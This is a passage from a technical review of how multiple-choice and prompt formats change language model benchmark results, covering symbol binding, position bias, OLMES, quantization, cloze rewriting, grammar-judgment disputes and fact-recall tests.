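where q is the share of questions whose correct answer is A and c is the accuracy with continuation scoring. For a model that always picks A, q is also its lettered score. This prediction comes remarkably close to the published results of two models whose lettered scores were at chance:

| Model and test | Lettered (%) | Continuation (%) | Predicted (%) | With the sorter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
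| Llama 3.2 1B, HellaSwag | 25.1 | 62.7 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, PIQA | 49.1 | 76.7 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HellaSwag | 25.2 | 78.5 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIQA | 51.6 | 81.2 | 90.9 | 91.0 |

The sorter could also have worked out some correct answers by itself, since it trained on tens of thousands of similar questions. In both cases, the extra points would come from the sorter, not from hidden knowledge in the tested model. If the model is only guessing in one format, its answers in that format can add little else to the score.

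### Linking a letter to an answer

Some models lack the skill of matching an answer to its letter. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call this skill symbol binding. They gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, and it chose A, for pizza. When they swapped pizza and French beans, it still chose A, which now stood for French beans.

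To measure symbol binding, the team presented each question with its options in every possible order, which makes 24 orders for four options. They counted how often the model chose its own most frequent answer:

agreement = (orders in which the model chose its most frequent answer) / (all orders).

A model that always matches each letter to its text correctly scores 100%, even if its answer is wrong. One that always picks A scores 25%, because each option comes first in a quarter of the orders. On 100 OpenBookQA questions, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. Codex (GPT-3 further trained on code) and the largest InstructGPT (GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions) scored highest, and GPT-3 itself scored about half as high.

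Robinson and colleagues then compared accuracy in both formats, with five solved examples in the prompt. The continuation scores below are the best of three normalizations:

| Test | GPT-3, continuation | GPT-3, letters | Codex, continuation | Codex, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 57.4 | 41.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |
| StoryCloze (endings for a short story) | 76.4 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| RACE-M (English exams, middle school) | 57.2 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 89.2 |

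Codex started from GPT-3's parameters and, according to the team, was trained further only on Python files. It is unlikely to have learned much school science from them, yet its lettered score on OpenBookQA is twice GPT-3's, while its continuation score is only 8 points higher. Most of the lettered gain therefore probably came from better symbol binding. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on code helps with this because programs constantly use short names and index numbers to stand for other things.

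StoryCloze also doesn't fit the explanation by task type. It is a continuation task like HellaSwag, but Codex did far better on it when choosing a letter, even zero-shot (97.5% against 80.3%). On PIQA, Codex did worse with letters (73.7% against 83.7%). Robinson and colleagues point out that some PIQA options are unusually long, which may make them harder to link to a letter.

In zero-shot tests of Codex across 20 datasets, having the model choose a letter beat continuation scoring by an average of 8.3 points. This is a conservative estimate, because continuation scoring used whichever normalization did best on each test set.

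One reason for the gap is that continuation scores depend on how an answer is written as well as what it means. Randomly changing letters in the options to upper or lower case, so that "lollipop" might become "lOLliPoP", lowered continuation scores by 12.4 points on average and lettered scores by 1.3. Random extra spaces had a similar effect. These changes made the correct answers less probable as text without making the questions harder. Cosmos QA, a reading test whose published options have irregular spacing, had the largest zero-shot gap in favour of letters, at 32.5 points.

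### Letter and position bias

A model with poor symbol binding still has to pick a letter and often favours one, which can produce very misleading scores when the correct answers aren't evenly spread across the letters. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, found an extreme case with HaluEval, a test in which the model chooses between a correct answer and a made-up one. In their version, the correct answer comes first in every item.

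| Model | Letters, correct answer first (%) | Letters, correct answer second (%) | Continuation scoring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 97.5 | 0.5 | 47.6 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 18.8 | 80.2 | 54.5 |

SmolLM2-135M looks nearly perfect when the options are in the dataset's order, because it almost always picks the first option, which is usually correct in that order. Averaged over the two orders, accuracy is 49.0% for SmolLM2 and 49.5% for TinyLlama, about what guessing would give.

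In these prompts the first option is always A, so the experiment can't separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the position. Averaging over option orders removes the advantage either preference gives, but it can't recover what the model would have answered without that preference. For example, a model that always picks A scores 50% on a two-option test averaged over both orders, whatever it knows.

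Training can reduce the bias, but not all methods work reliably. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) reports severe bias in models trained to output only the correct letter. Training them to output the answer text with the letter, which might be expected to strengthen the link between the two, did not clearly reduce the bias.

### Taking the better of two scores

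Since weak models can't use letters and strong models do better with them, any single format will misrepresent some models. Gu and colleagues address this in OLMES, their standard for testing models without instruction tuning, by having the tester run both formats and report the higher score. OLMES puts five solved examples in each prompt, so its scores aren't zero-shot.

Their comparison of 15 models shows why they wanted such a rule. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models were near chance when choosing a letter but above chance with continuation scoring. Llama3-70B, the strongest, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with continuation scoring. Using only continuation scoring would greatly understate Llama3-70B's ability, and the weak models would appear to know nothing if they were tested only with letters.

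The same change happens within one model as it trains. Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU and found that its lettered score stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, while its continuation score was already rising. The lettered score later overtook the continuation score, which levelled off. A developer who tracked only the lettered score would have seen no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump.

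Mixing formats without saying so has caused confusion. On Hugging Face's public leaderboard, which used continuation scoring, Llama2-13B got 59.4% on ARC-Challenge and Llama3-8B got 60.2%. Meta, their developer, reported 67.6% and 78.6% when the models chose a letter. The gap between the models was 0.8 points on the leaderboard and 11 points in Meta's results, although both sources used 25 examples in the prompt.

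Taking the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate accuracy, but the effect is small. On ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172 questions, a model that guessed independently in both formats would gain about 0.7 points on average. The gaps between formats are often more than ten times as large.

A bigger problem is that two models may be scored in different formats. OLMES gives Llama2-7B 54.2% on ARC-Challenge, from continuation scoring, and Llama2-13B 67.3%, from letters, a lead of 13.1 points for the larger model. Hugging Face measured a lead of 6.3 points using continuation scoring for both models, and Meta measured 13.9 using letters for both. The larger model may know more science, be better at using letters, or benefit more from seeing the options, and the OLMES scores don't separate these effects.

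The rule is fair for comparing how well each model can do on a test in a format it can handle. That comparison is useful to developers choosing a model to build on, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) uses the rule this way to compare models of different sizes. The rule is less fair for comparing stored knowledge, because the prompt lists the options only for models scored with letters. Testers could avoid this problem by reporting both scores, which they have to compute anyway. Gu and colleagues mark the scores that come from letters and give the results for both formats in an appendix.

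### Which format gives developers a useful signal?

Developers often train several small models on different texts and use the test results to choose the text for a larger model. Qian and colleagues studied this practice with 26 models of 2 billion parameters that differ only in their training text. Each model was trained on a single language (Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish).

The two set-ups ranked the six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders and would have led to opposite choices. Kendall's tau between the rankings was −0.6, which means that 12 of the 15 pairs of models were in reverse order. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web pages, came first in one set-up and last in the other. Two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top.

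| Part of the set-up | Set-up A | Set-up B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Continuation scoring | Lettered options |
| Measure | Accuracy | Probability of the correct answer |
| Length normalization | None | By characters |
| Scale for each test | Chance level counts as zero | Distance from the average score |
| Final average | Over categories of tests | Over single tests |

Both set-ups used five solved examples and took the best result from several prompts. Length normalization can't matter much in set-up B, where every answer is a single letter. The choice of measure could also matter a great deal, separately from the format. Suppose two models can only guess among four letters. One puts all its probability on the letters, so the correct letter gets 0.25 on average. The other puts half its probability on other words, so the correct letter gets 0.125 on average. Set-up B would rank the first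 model higher, although neither is better at picking the correct answer. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how much total probability each model puts on the letters.

The team compared pairs of set-ups that differed in only one respect, to isolate the effect of each choice. They checked whether scores rose steadily during training and were clearly above chance, and whether the ranking of the models stayed stable from one checkpoint to the next. A format "wins" a comparison if it does better on one of these measures, so a win doesn't mean higher accuracy.

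| Format | Win rate, 2-billion-parameter models (%) | Win rate, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation scoring | 76 | 61 |
| Lettered options | 20 | 38 |

For the small models, lettered scores gave the steadier rise during training in 2% of comparisons, compared with 30% for the larger models. They gave the more stable rankings in 33% of comparisons for the small models and 71% for the larger ones. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that models learned to use letters only after a lot of training. The evidence is thin, though. Only the Finnish and Norwegian tests exist in more than one format, so 13 of the 26 small models contributed to the comparison, and there were only three larger models. Qian and colleagues call the differences by size suggestive.

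The Norwegian tests also include the hybrid. For the larger models, it came out ahead of both other formats under all three of the team's methods for choosing a set-up. For the small models, it came below continuation scoring and above letters in the overall ranking. This suggests that giving a letter is harder for small models than dealing with a list of options, but the hybrid results come from only one language.

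### When the format changes the effect of compression

Abbas and colleagues asked whether the format also changes the measured effect of modifying a model. They studied quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's parameters with fewer bits. Developers usually test a model before and after quantization and attribute any change in the score to the lost precision.

The team took eight instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They scored the same items in both formats on HaluEval, on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), on BBQ (social bias) and on ARC-Easy as a control. The zero-shot results for one model on HaluEval, SmolLM2-1.7B, show how far the answers can differ:

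| Scoring method | Change in accuracy from 16 to 4 bits (points) |
|---|---|
| Continuation, average log-probability per token | +9.8 |
| Continuation, summed log-probability | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Letters, correct answer first | −13.6 |
| Letters, average of both orders | −7.3 |

Depending on the method, quantization made this model much better at spotting made-up answers, much worse, or neither.

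This is not an isolated case. Across 64 comparisons of a quantized model with its original, the changes measured with continuation scoring and with letters had a rank correlation of only 0.10. Some disagreement is inevitable because the scores are noisy, so Abbas and colleagues estimated how high the correlation could be. They split the items at random into halves and checked how well the changes on one half matched those on the other. This gave a reliability of 0.70 for continuation scoring and 0.84 for letters. If both formats measured the same change, the correlation would be about

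√(0.70 × 0.84) ≈ 0.77.

Noise therefore can't explain a correlation of 0.10.

Position bias explains part of the difference between the two methods. When quantized to 4 bits, five of the eight models chose the first option more often and three chose it less often. If the correct answer comes first, such a shift looks like a change in knowledge. But rotating the options on HaluEval, ARC-Easy and BBQ so that each appeared once in every position still gave a correlation with continuation scoring of only 0.13. Seeing the options, or having to give a letter, must also affect quantized models in some other way.

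Several conclusions about trustworthiness changed with the scoring:

- **Truthfulness.** Letters showed a significant effect of quantization on TruthfulQA in 10 of 32 tests, and continuation scoring in none of 48. The correct answer always comes first in the dataset's order, so Abbas and colleagues attribute most of the lettered effects to position bias.
- **Made-up answers.** With continuation scoring by average log-probability, six of the eight models changed significantly on HaluEval at 4 bits. None of these effects held up under both of the other continuation rules, and three reversed in one of the lettered orders.
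- **Social bias.** Some BBQ questions don't contain enough information, so the right answer is "unknown". Even before quantization, Llama-3.2-1B chose it for 0.6% of these questions with continuation scoring and 47.8% with letters. The same model would look hopelessly prone to jump to conclusions in one format and fairly careful in the other.

By contrast, 4-bit models refused harmful requests less often under every method of detecting refusals. The models wrote free-form replies, so the multiple-choice format did not affect this result.

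Abbas and colleagues recommend continuation scoring for small models, reported under more than one normalization. They also advise against using letters as a check, even when the options are rotated. This advice makes sense for models that mostly answer by position, but continuation scoring was not a stable reference either. Of the ten effects that were significant by average log-probability, only one remained significant in the same direction under both other continuation rules. A disagreement between the formats also doesn't show which one is closer to the truth. On ARC-Easy, four of the eight models scored higher with letters, so even some models below 2 billion parameters can use them.

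## Completing a statement versus answering a question

A fair way to compare blanks and questions is to give both to the same model. Dou and Peng (2022) did this in *Zero-Shot Commonsense Question Answering with Cloze Translation and Consistency Optimization*, using ALBERT-xxlarge, a large relative of BERT. They rewrote multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge as statements with a blank, which they call cloze translation. For example, "What do people aim to do at work?" becomes "People aim to [MASK] at work." They then put each answer option into the blank and chose the option whose full sentence had the highest average log-probability per token.

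### Turning questions into blanks

Dou and Peng tried four ways of rewriting the questions. The scores are for ALBERT without any further training:

| Version | How the team made it | CommonsenseQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) | SocialIQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | Put the answer straight after the question | 28.5 | 33.0 | 40.5 |
| Blank, by rules | Parsed the question, restored the word order of a statement, and replaced "where" with "at [MASK]", "why" with "because [MASK]" and so on | 48.7 | 39.8 | 42.0 |
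| Blank, by unsupervised translation | Used a network that had learned from separate collections of questions and statements | 42.9 | 39.2 | 38.8 |
| Blank, by supervised translation | Trained a network on pairs that took about 40 hours to write by hand | 49.0 | 39.8 | 41.4 |
| Blank, by editing | Trained a network to keep, delete or add single words | 48.5 | 38.6 | 40.8 |

Using simple grammar rules to rewrite CommonsenseQA questions as statements with a blank raised ALBERT's score by 20 points, with the same parameters and answer options. Dou and Peng also had an unsupervised network rewrite the questions. When they checked 100 of them, the network had rewritten only 52 correctly, compared with 86 for the rules. One of its failures was "The island country is a popular ferret in [MASK]." ALBERT still scored 14 points higher with the network's rewrites than with the original questions.

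The 20 points probably overstate how much asking a question hurts performance, because the original questions had no cue such as "Answer:" before the option, and its absence probably also hurt decoders on CommonsenseQA. Dou and Peng didn't test a question ending in "Answer: [MASK]", which would have been a stronger baseline. The gains were also much smaller on OpenBookQA and almost disappeared on SocialIQA, which is about people's feelings and motives.

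When Dou and Peng trained ALBERT on all the labelled questions, fill-in-the-blank statements no longer had a reliable advantage. They attribute this to errors in turning questions into statements. Another likely reason is that training taught ALBERT to handle questions, so it no longer needed the more familiar format.

Training ALBERT to agree with its own majority answer across several rewritings of each question brought its CommonsenseQA score to 61.1%. This method uses no correct answers, but it uses CommonsenseQA's training questions and changes the model, so the result isn't a score for the original ALBERT.

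Fill-in-the-blank prompts helped GPT-2 less than they helped the encoder RoBERTa. In an encoder, the option in the blank affects the probability of every other word in the sentence. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so in "People aim to [option] at work", it gives "People aim to" the same probability for every option. Only the probabilities of the option and "at work" can differ.

### Questions about the model's own predictions

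A tester can read a decoder's next-word probabilities directly or ask the model which word comes next. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. For example, a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The tester can measure those probabilities directly, or quote the phrase and ask what word is most likely to follow. Hu and Levy call this question a metalinguistic prompt because it asks about language. If a model could report its own predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same probabilities.

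They used four kinds of prompt, ordered by how far each is from plain next-word prediction:

| Prompt | What the model reads before it answers |
|---|---|
| Direct | "The archer released the" |
| Simple question | A question about which word comes next, then "The archer released the" |
| Instruction | "You are a helpful writing assistant", a request for the next word, then "The archer released the" |
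| Complex question | "The archer released the", then the question, then "Answer:" |

With a simple question or an instruction, the model can still succeed by ignoring the request and continuing the unfinished sentence, but a complex question prevents this because the sentence no longer comes right before the answer.

Hu and Levy tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family on four tasks:

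- Predicting the last word of a sentence, for 384 simple statements and 222 news items that were too recent to be in the training data.
- Choosing the more plausible of two words, such as "arrow" or "interview" for the archer, in 395 sentences.
- Judging whether a single sentence is good English, with "Yes" or "No".
- Choosing the better of two sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", by answering "1" or "2".

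For the two grammar tasks, the direct method compares the probabilities of the two full sentences. This method nearly always gave the best results, and its results tended to correlate less with the prompted results as the prompt or the task moved further from next-word prediction.

The comparison is uneven when the prompt contains only one sentence, because the direct method uses both sentences of a pair. When the prompt contained both, accuracy rose for every model that had been above chance. Some of the models' apparent weakness in judging grammar therefore came from having no second sentence for comparison.

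There were exceptions. The smallest Flan-T5 predicted last words best with an instruction. In a small trial with Chinese sentence pairs, davinci-003, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, scored about 60% with direct probabilities and 80% with questions. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may need some Chinese text before it can score a Chinese sentence well. If so, testing a sentence on its own isn't neutral either, since the lack of context can lower the score.

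Hu and Levy conclude that failure on a metalinguistic prompt isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge being tested. They propose borrowing a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A model's competence would be in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and its performance in its answers to prompts. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. People can correct a slip given more time, but a model's parameters and the preceding text fix its probabilities, so Katzir argues that its errors are failures of competence.

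Katzir's argument is weaker for models that can write out their reasoning before answering, because extra time changes their results. Hu and Levy's practical conclusion doesn't depend on the word "competence". A model that reliably prefers "The keys are" to "The keys is" has learned something about agreement, even if it can't answer a question about it.

### Why questions may hurt small models more

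Developmental psychologists have a similar problem with children, who may fail a test because they didn't understand the question or couldn't hold all its parts in memory. These extra difficulties are called task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that they would hurt weak models more than strong ones. They tested 13 decoders without instruction tuning, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and compared an easier and a harder way of testing each of four abilities:

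| Ability | Lower demands | Higher demands |
|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Choose from a list | Write the answer |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Choose between the right and the tempting answer | Write the answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Read the word's probability | Ask which word comes next |
| Recognising grammatical sentences | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which sentence is more correct |

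For the tasks with right and wrong answers, they measured the "demand gap" in log odds:

gap = log[a_low / (1 − a_low)] − log[a_high / (1 − a_high)],

where a_low is the accuracy with lower demands and a_high the accuracy with higher demands. Log odds partly correct for the fact that scores near 100% have little room to differ. For example, a gap between 80% and 60% is 0.98 in log odds, while one between 95% and 90% is 0.75, although the difference in percentage points is only a quarter as large.

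The gap generally shrank as models grew, a statistically significant effect for every ability except resisting tempting answers. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo-7B at ten points in its training and found that the easier methods gave good results earlier, much as OLMo could score answer texts long before it could answer with letters.

The evidence from the two tasks with written answers is weaker than it looks. A model without the relevant ability will sometimes pick the right option from a list by chance, but it will almost never write the right answer by chance. If such a model scores 50% when choosing between two answers and 5% when writing, its demand gap is 2.9, which is very large even though the model has no hidden ability. Pythia-1B's gap for tempting answers was infinite because its written score was zero.

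Guessing doesn't cause this problem in the grammar test, where chance is 50% with both methods, or in word prediction, which isn't scored by accuracy. The word-prediction result is more convincing. The grammar result was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the gap hardly changed with model size in the Pythia and OLMo families, whose models stayed near chance when asked about sentences.

### The dispute over grammar tests

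The choice of test has led linguists to opposite conclusions about the same models. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked davinci-002, davinci-003 and ChatGPT whether sentences were grammatically correct in English. They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked about each one ten times. The models were right 57.2% of the time, slightly above chance, and answered "yes" in 74.7% of cases.

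Davinci-003 answered "yes" 89.1% of the time and had an accuracy of 55.6%, which means it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and rejected only about 17% of the ungrammatical ones. The models also changed their answers when asked again. Sampling answers at random produces some variation, but 80 human participants were more consistent and better at spotting ungrammatical sentences. Dentella and colleagues concluded that these models don't have human-like language abilities.

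In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) tested the same material differently. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant point of grammar, and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. Models scored at or near 100% on all the constructions except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "the athlete who the restaurant had hired". People were below chance on those sentences too, at 47.1%.

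The difference in probability between the two sentences also predicted how many people would accept a sentence. For the two davinci models, surprisal (negative log-probability) correlated with acceptance at −0.74 and −0.67. Much of this correlation would appear even if the models only separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, so it isn't strong evidence that they share people's finer judgments.

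In *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024), Dentella's team objected that Hu and colleagues had replaced absolute judgments of single sentences with relative judgments of pairs. People had to judge one sentence at a time, while the models got a second sentence that pointed to the possible error. The team therefore looked for a single probability cut-off that would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best cut-off classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci-002 and 58% for davinci-003, about as badly as the models had done when asked directly.

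A cut-off is a poor test of grammatical knowledge, though, because the probability of a sentence depends on much more than grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains this by separating the message from the way a sentence expresses it. In simplified form,

log P(sentence) = log P(message) + log P(wording | message).

One of the grammatical test sentences has 26 words and describes a student, a card catalogue and an ancient manuscript. Almost any model will assign a higher probability to "I eated an apple" because it is short and its message is ordinary. The failure of a probability cut-off is therefore not evidence that the models lack grammatical knowledge, since raw probability also depends on length and meaning. When two sentences have the same message, its effect cancels out, and the difference in probability mostly reflects the wording. To answer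 a question about one sentence, a model has to separate grammar from length and meaning without that comparison.

Hu and colleagues also gave models the exact prompt that people had seen, which asked for "C" if the sentence was correct and "N" if it wasn't. Davinci-003 lost its preference for "yes" but stayed near chance, so Dentella and colleagues' finding of low accuracy held up for this model, even though the bias depended on the wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, however, did better than people. The objection about pairs doesn't apply, because the models judged single sentences. But the models may have seen the test sentences in training, since these were already public.

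*Language in vivo vs. in silico*, a follow-up to the original study, also found that GPT-4 was more accurate overall than people (80.3% against 76.1%). GPT-4 was better on grammatical sentences and worse on ungrammatical ones. The human score depends partly on a debatable answer key. For instance, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key marks as wrong.

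The two teams were largely measuring different abilities. The paired test is good evidence that the davinci models had learned many regularities of English grammar, and Dentella and colleagues' test is good evidence that the models couldn't use those regularities to judge a sentence when asked. Giving people and models the same test is the right way to compare how well they make such judgments, but it is less suitable for finding out what a model has learned, because people understand the question and a model may not. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) similarly warns against applying human standards to models without a reason to think those standards fit.

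*Explain-then-Process* (2025) describes one way models go wrong when asked whether sentences are acceptable. They often begin by paraphrasing or translating the sentences, and lose the detail that matters. In its example, "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" is acceptable and "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes" isn't, but a paraphrase that moves "only" removes the difference.

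### Facts that a model can complete but not recall

Much stronger models show a similar gap with facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 Wikipedia facts to find out whether a model that answers wrongly lacks the fact or can't retrieve it. They tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

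| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Completion | Continue the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before "Bobby Paterson" |
| Question in context | Read the same opening, then answer a question about the bassist |
| Direct questions (two wordings) | Name the bassist, without the article |
| Reverse questions (two wordings) | Name the band that Paterson formed with the others, without the article |

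Each model gave eight answers to every question, and another model graded them. The grade is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

and the model passes if g(q) is above 0.5. Calderon and colleagues call a fact "encoded" if the model passes at least one of the two tasks with the article's opening. They call it "known" only if the model passes all four questions without it.

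GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. The strongest models failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when they answered without first writing out intermediate reasoning. With this reasoning, called thinking, they still failed to recall 11% to 12%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main problem for the best models is now retrieving facts rather than storing them.

The article's opening could give the answer away, as passages did for BERT, but that probably isn't the main reason for the high encoding rates. Gemma3-1B, the smallest model, got the same openings and failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the largest Gemma3, with 27 billion parameters, failed to encode 23%. A small model may also be worse at using clues, but the team had selected facts that are hard to guess from the text.

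### One success in two, or four in four

The two definitions would produce a large gap even if the article's opening gave no help at all. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task, independently of the others, with or without the article. The share of facts that it encodes is then

1 − (1 − 0.9)² = 99%,

and the share that it knows is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

These numbers are close to the published ones, although every task is equally easy for this imaginary model. Real results for the same fact aren't independent, so the calculation doesn't explain the whole gap. But it shows that we can't treat the difference between "encoded" and "known" as the share of facts a model has stored and lost access to.

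Calderon and colleagues chose the definitions deliberately, arguing that one success in context is enough to show that a fact is stored, and that someone who knows a fact should be able to answer any reasonable question about it. Each idea makes sense on its own, but comparing the pass rate on single questions with and without the article would be a fairer way to measure how much harder recall is.

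Some results support the team's conclusion more directly. When the team raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, which requires every graded answer to be correct, encoding stayed close to complete for the strongest models. These models were therefore reliably right on at least one of the two tasks when given the article's opening, rather than passing one by luck.

The reverse questions are a further difficulty because both encoding tasks require the model to name the bassist, so passing them doesn't show that it can get from the bassist to the band. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. A model that learned "A is B" may fail when asked what B is, a problem researchers call the reversal curse.

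In a multiple-choice version, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have stored the link in both directions and only have trouble retrieving it. A simpler possibility is that the models need only the direct link. If the options include Love and Money, a model can recall who played bass in that band and notice that the name matches the one in the question. The multiple-choice result is still good evidence that the fact is stored in some form and that models fail to retrieve it when the question has no options.

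Rare facts show a similar pattern. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Calderon and colleagues infer that rare facts are mostly stored but hard to recall. However, requiring four successes magnifies small differences in reliability, so some of the gap's growth from 5 to 21 points comes from the definitions.

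### Wording made little difference, but thinking helped

Each direct and reverse question had one version close to Wikipedia's wording and one in more natural English. The team compared success rates for the two versions in 104 statistical tests, covering every model with and without thinking, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. BERT's answers, by contrast, often changed when the prompt did.

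Newer models are probably less sensitive to wording, but the questions were also easier to interpret than many of the blanks BERT had to fill. A program had checked each question with web searches and removed those with more than one possible answer, so both versions made clear what kind of answer to give. Equal success rates also don't mean that a model answered the same questions correctly in both versions, because it could fail on 100 facts in one wording and 100 different facts in the other.

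Thinking had a much larger effect. It let models trained to think before answering recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't know without thinking, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The questions don't require several steps of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. A model that can't immediately name the club where Oasis first played might recall details about the band's early years in Manchester that could lead it to the answer.

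These models also got more of their eight answers right when they were thinking, so the gain didn't come only from more varied answers that occasionally included the right one. The Gemma3 models with at least 4 billion parameters, which the team had simply prompted to reason step by step, were more likely to get at least one answer right when thinking but less likely to succeed consistently.

Still, the comparison between encoded and unencoded facts exaggerates the effect. An encoded fact counts as unknown even if the model passed three of the four questions, so it may need only one more success. A fact that the model couldn't complete even when given the article is likely to be much further from passing. Some facts near the pass mark would also count as known if the team asked again without letting the model think. Running that control would show how much of the 40% to 65% is due to chance.

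### When the provider hides the probabilities

Several of these experiments can't be run on commercial models because their providers don't reveal the token probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI removed access to the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models. Hu and Frank could test only open models for the same reason.

*Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge written by more than 350 researchers for 141 language varieties, has two formats for every item. The completion format uses continuation scoring, normalized by length in bytes. In the generation format, the model writes a reply of up to 2,048 tokens, and a program searches it for the answer. The generation format works with every model, and *Global PIQA* recommends it for most purposes. It keeps the completion format for models without instruction tuning, but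 warns that this format can be difficult for them without solved examples.

Generation lets a model write out its reasoning before it answers and is closer to how people use these models. But it also tests whether the model can follow instructions, and scores from the two formats aren't directly comparable, as with OLMES.

A tester who can't see the probabilities can estimate some of them by asking the same question repeatedly. The share of correct answers is an estimate of the probability that the model answers correctly, with a standard error of

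√(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is that probability and n is the number of answers. With eight answers, as in WikiProfile, and p = 0.5, the standard error is about 18 percentage points. That is a rough estimate for one fact, but the errors largely average out over 2,150 facts. Sampling even has an advantage over scoring a fixed answer text, because a good grader accepts every correct wording, and synonyms no longer compete.

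Unlikely answers are much harder to measure by sampling. If the right answer has a probability of 1% and the only other option has 0.1%, continuation scoring picks the right one, but eight sampled answers would include it only about 8% of the time. Sampling is practically useless for a grammar test with pairs of sentences, since a model will almost never write either sentence unprompted. The tester has to ask the model which sentence is better, preferably in both orders, and a wrong answer could then come from trouble with the question rather than with the grammar.

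## Encoder and decoder models tested on the same task

Suppose a tester puts the same facts to an encoder and a decoder, first as statements with a blank at the end and then as questions. The encoder's questions end in [MASK], and the decoder completes the statements by predicting the next word. These percentages are invented:

| | Blank | Question | Change from blank to question |
|---|---|---|---|
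| Encoder | 62 | 55 | −7 |
| Decoder | 66 | 78 | +12 |
| Decoder's lead | 4 | 23 | |

The usual comparison contains only two of these four scores, the encoder's on blanks and the decoder's on questions, and gives the decoder a lead of 16 points. There are two equally correct ways to divide those points between the model and the format:

78 − 62 = (66 − 62) + (78 − 66) = 4 + 12

78 − 62 = (55 − 62) + (78 − 55) = −7 + 23

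Changing the model accounts for 4 points when the tester changes it before the format, as in the first line, and for 23 points when the tester changes the format first, as in the second. The scores give no reason to prefer either order.

The decoder leads by 4 points on blanks and 23 on questions because questions raise its score and lower the encoder's. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size here is 23 − 4 = 19 points. Without it, the decoder would have the same lead in both formats, and a single number would describe the difference. An average of the two leads depends on how many tests use each format. Equal numbers of each give 13.5 points, but three sets of blanks and one set of questions give about 9 for the same two models.

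The 16-point gap is useful in practice because it measures how much better the decoder does when each model gets its usual test, but it doesn't measure how much more the decoder knows. The other two gaps don't measure that either, since a decoder may lead on questions simply because its developers trained it to answer them.

### A small encoder against GPT-3

In published comparisons, the models often differ in much more than the format of their prompts. *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling* (Min, Shi and colleagues, 2022) compares RoBERTa-large with GPT-3, which has about 500 times as many parameters, on nine zero-shot classification tests. Five of the tests ask whether a review is positive or negative. The others cover news topics, the topics of forum questions, subjectivity and whether one sentence follows from another. The averages below for each type of test are calculated from the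 paper's results on individual tests.

| Model and scoring rule | Five review tests (%) | Four other tests (%) | All nine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, label words at the blank | 82.2 | 59.4 | 72.1 |
| GPT-3, plain probabilities | 58.2 | 62.7 | 60.2 |
| GPT-3, divided by the prior | 73.6 | 64.4 | 69.5 |

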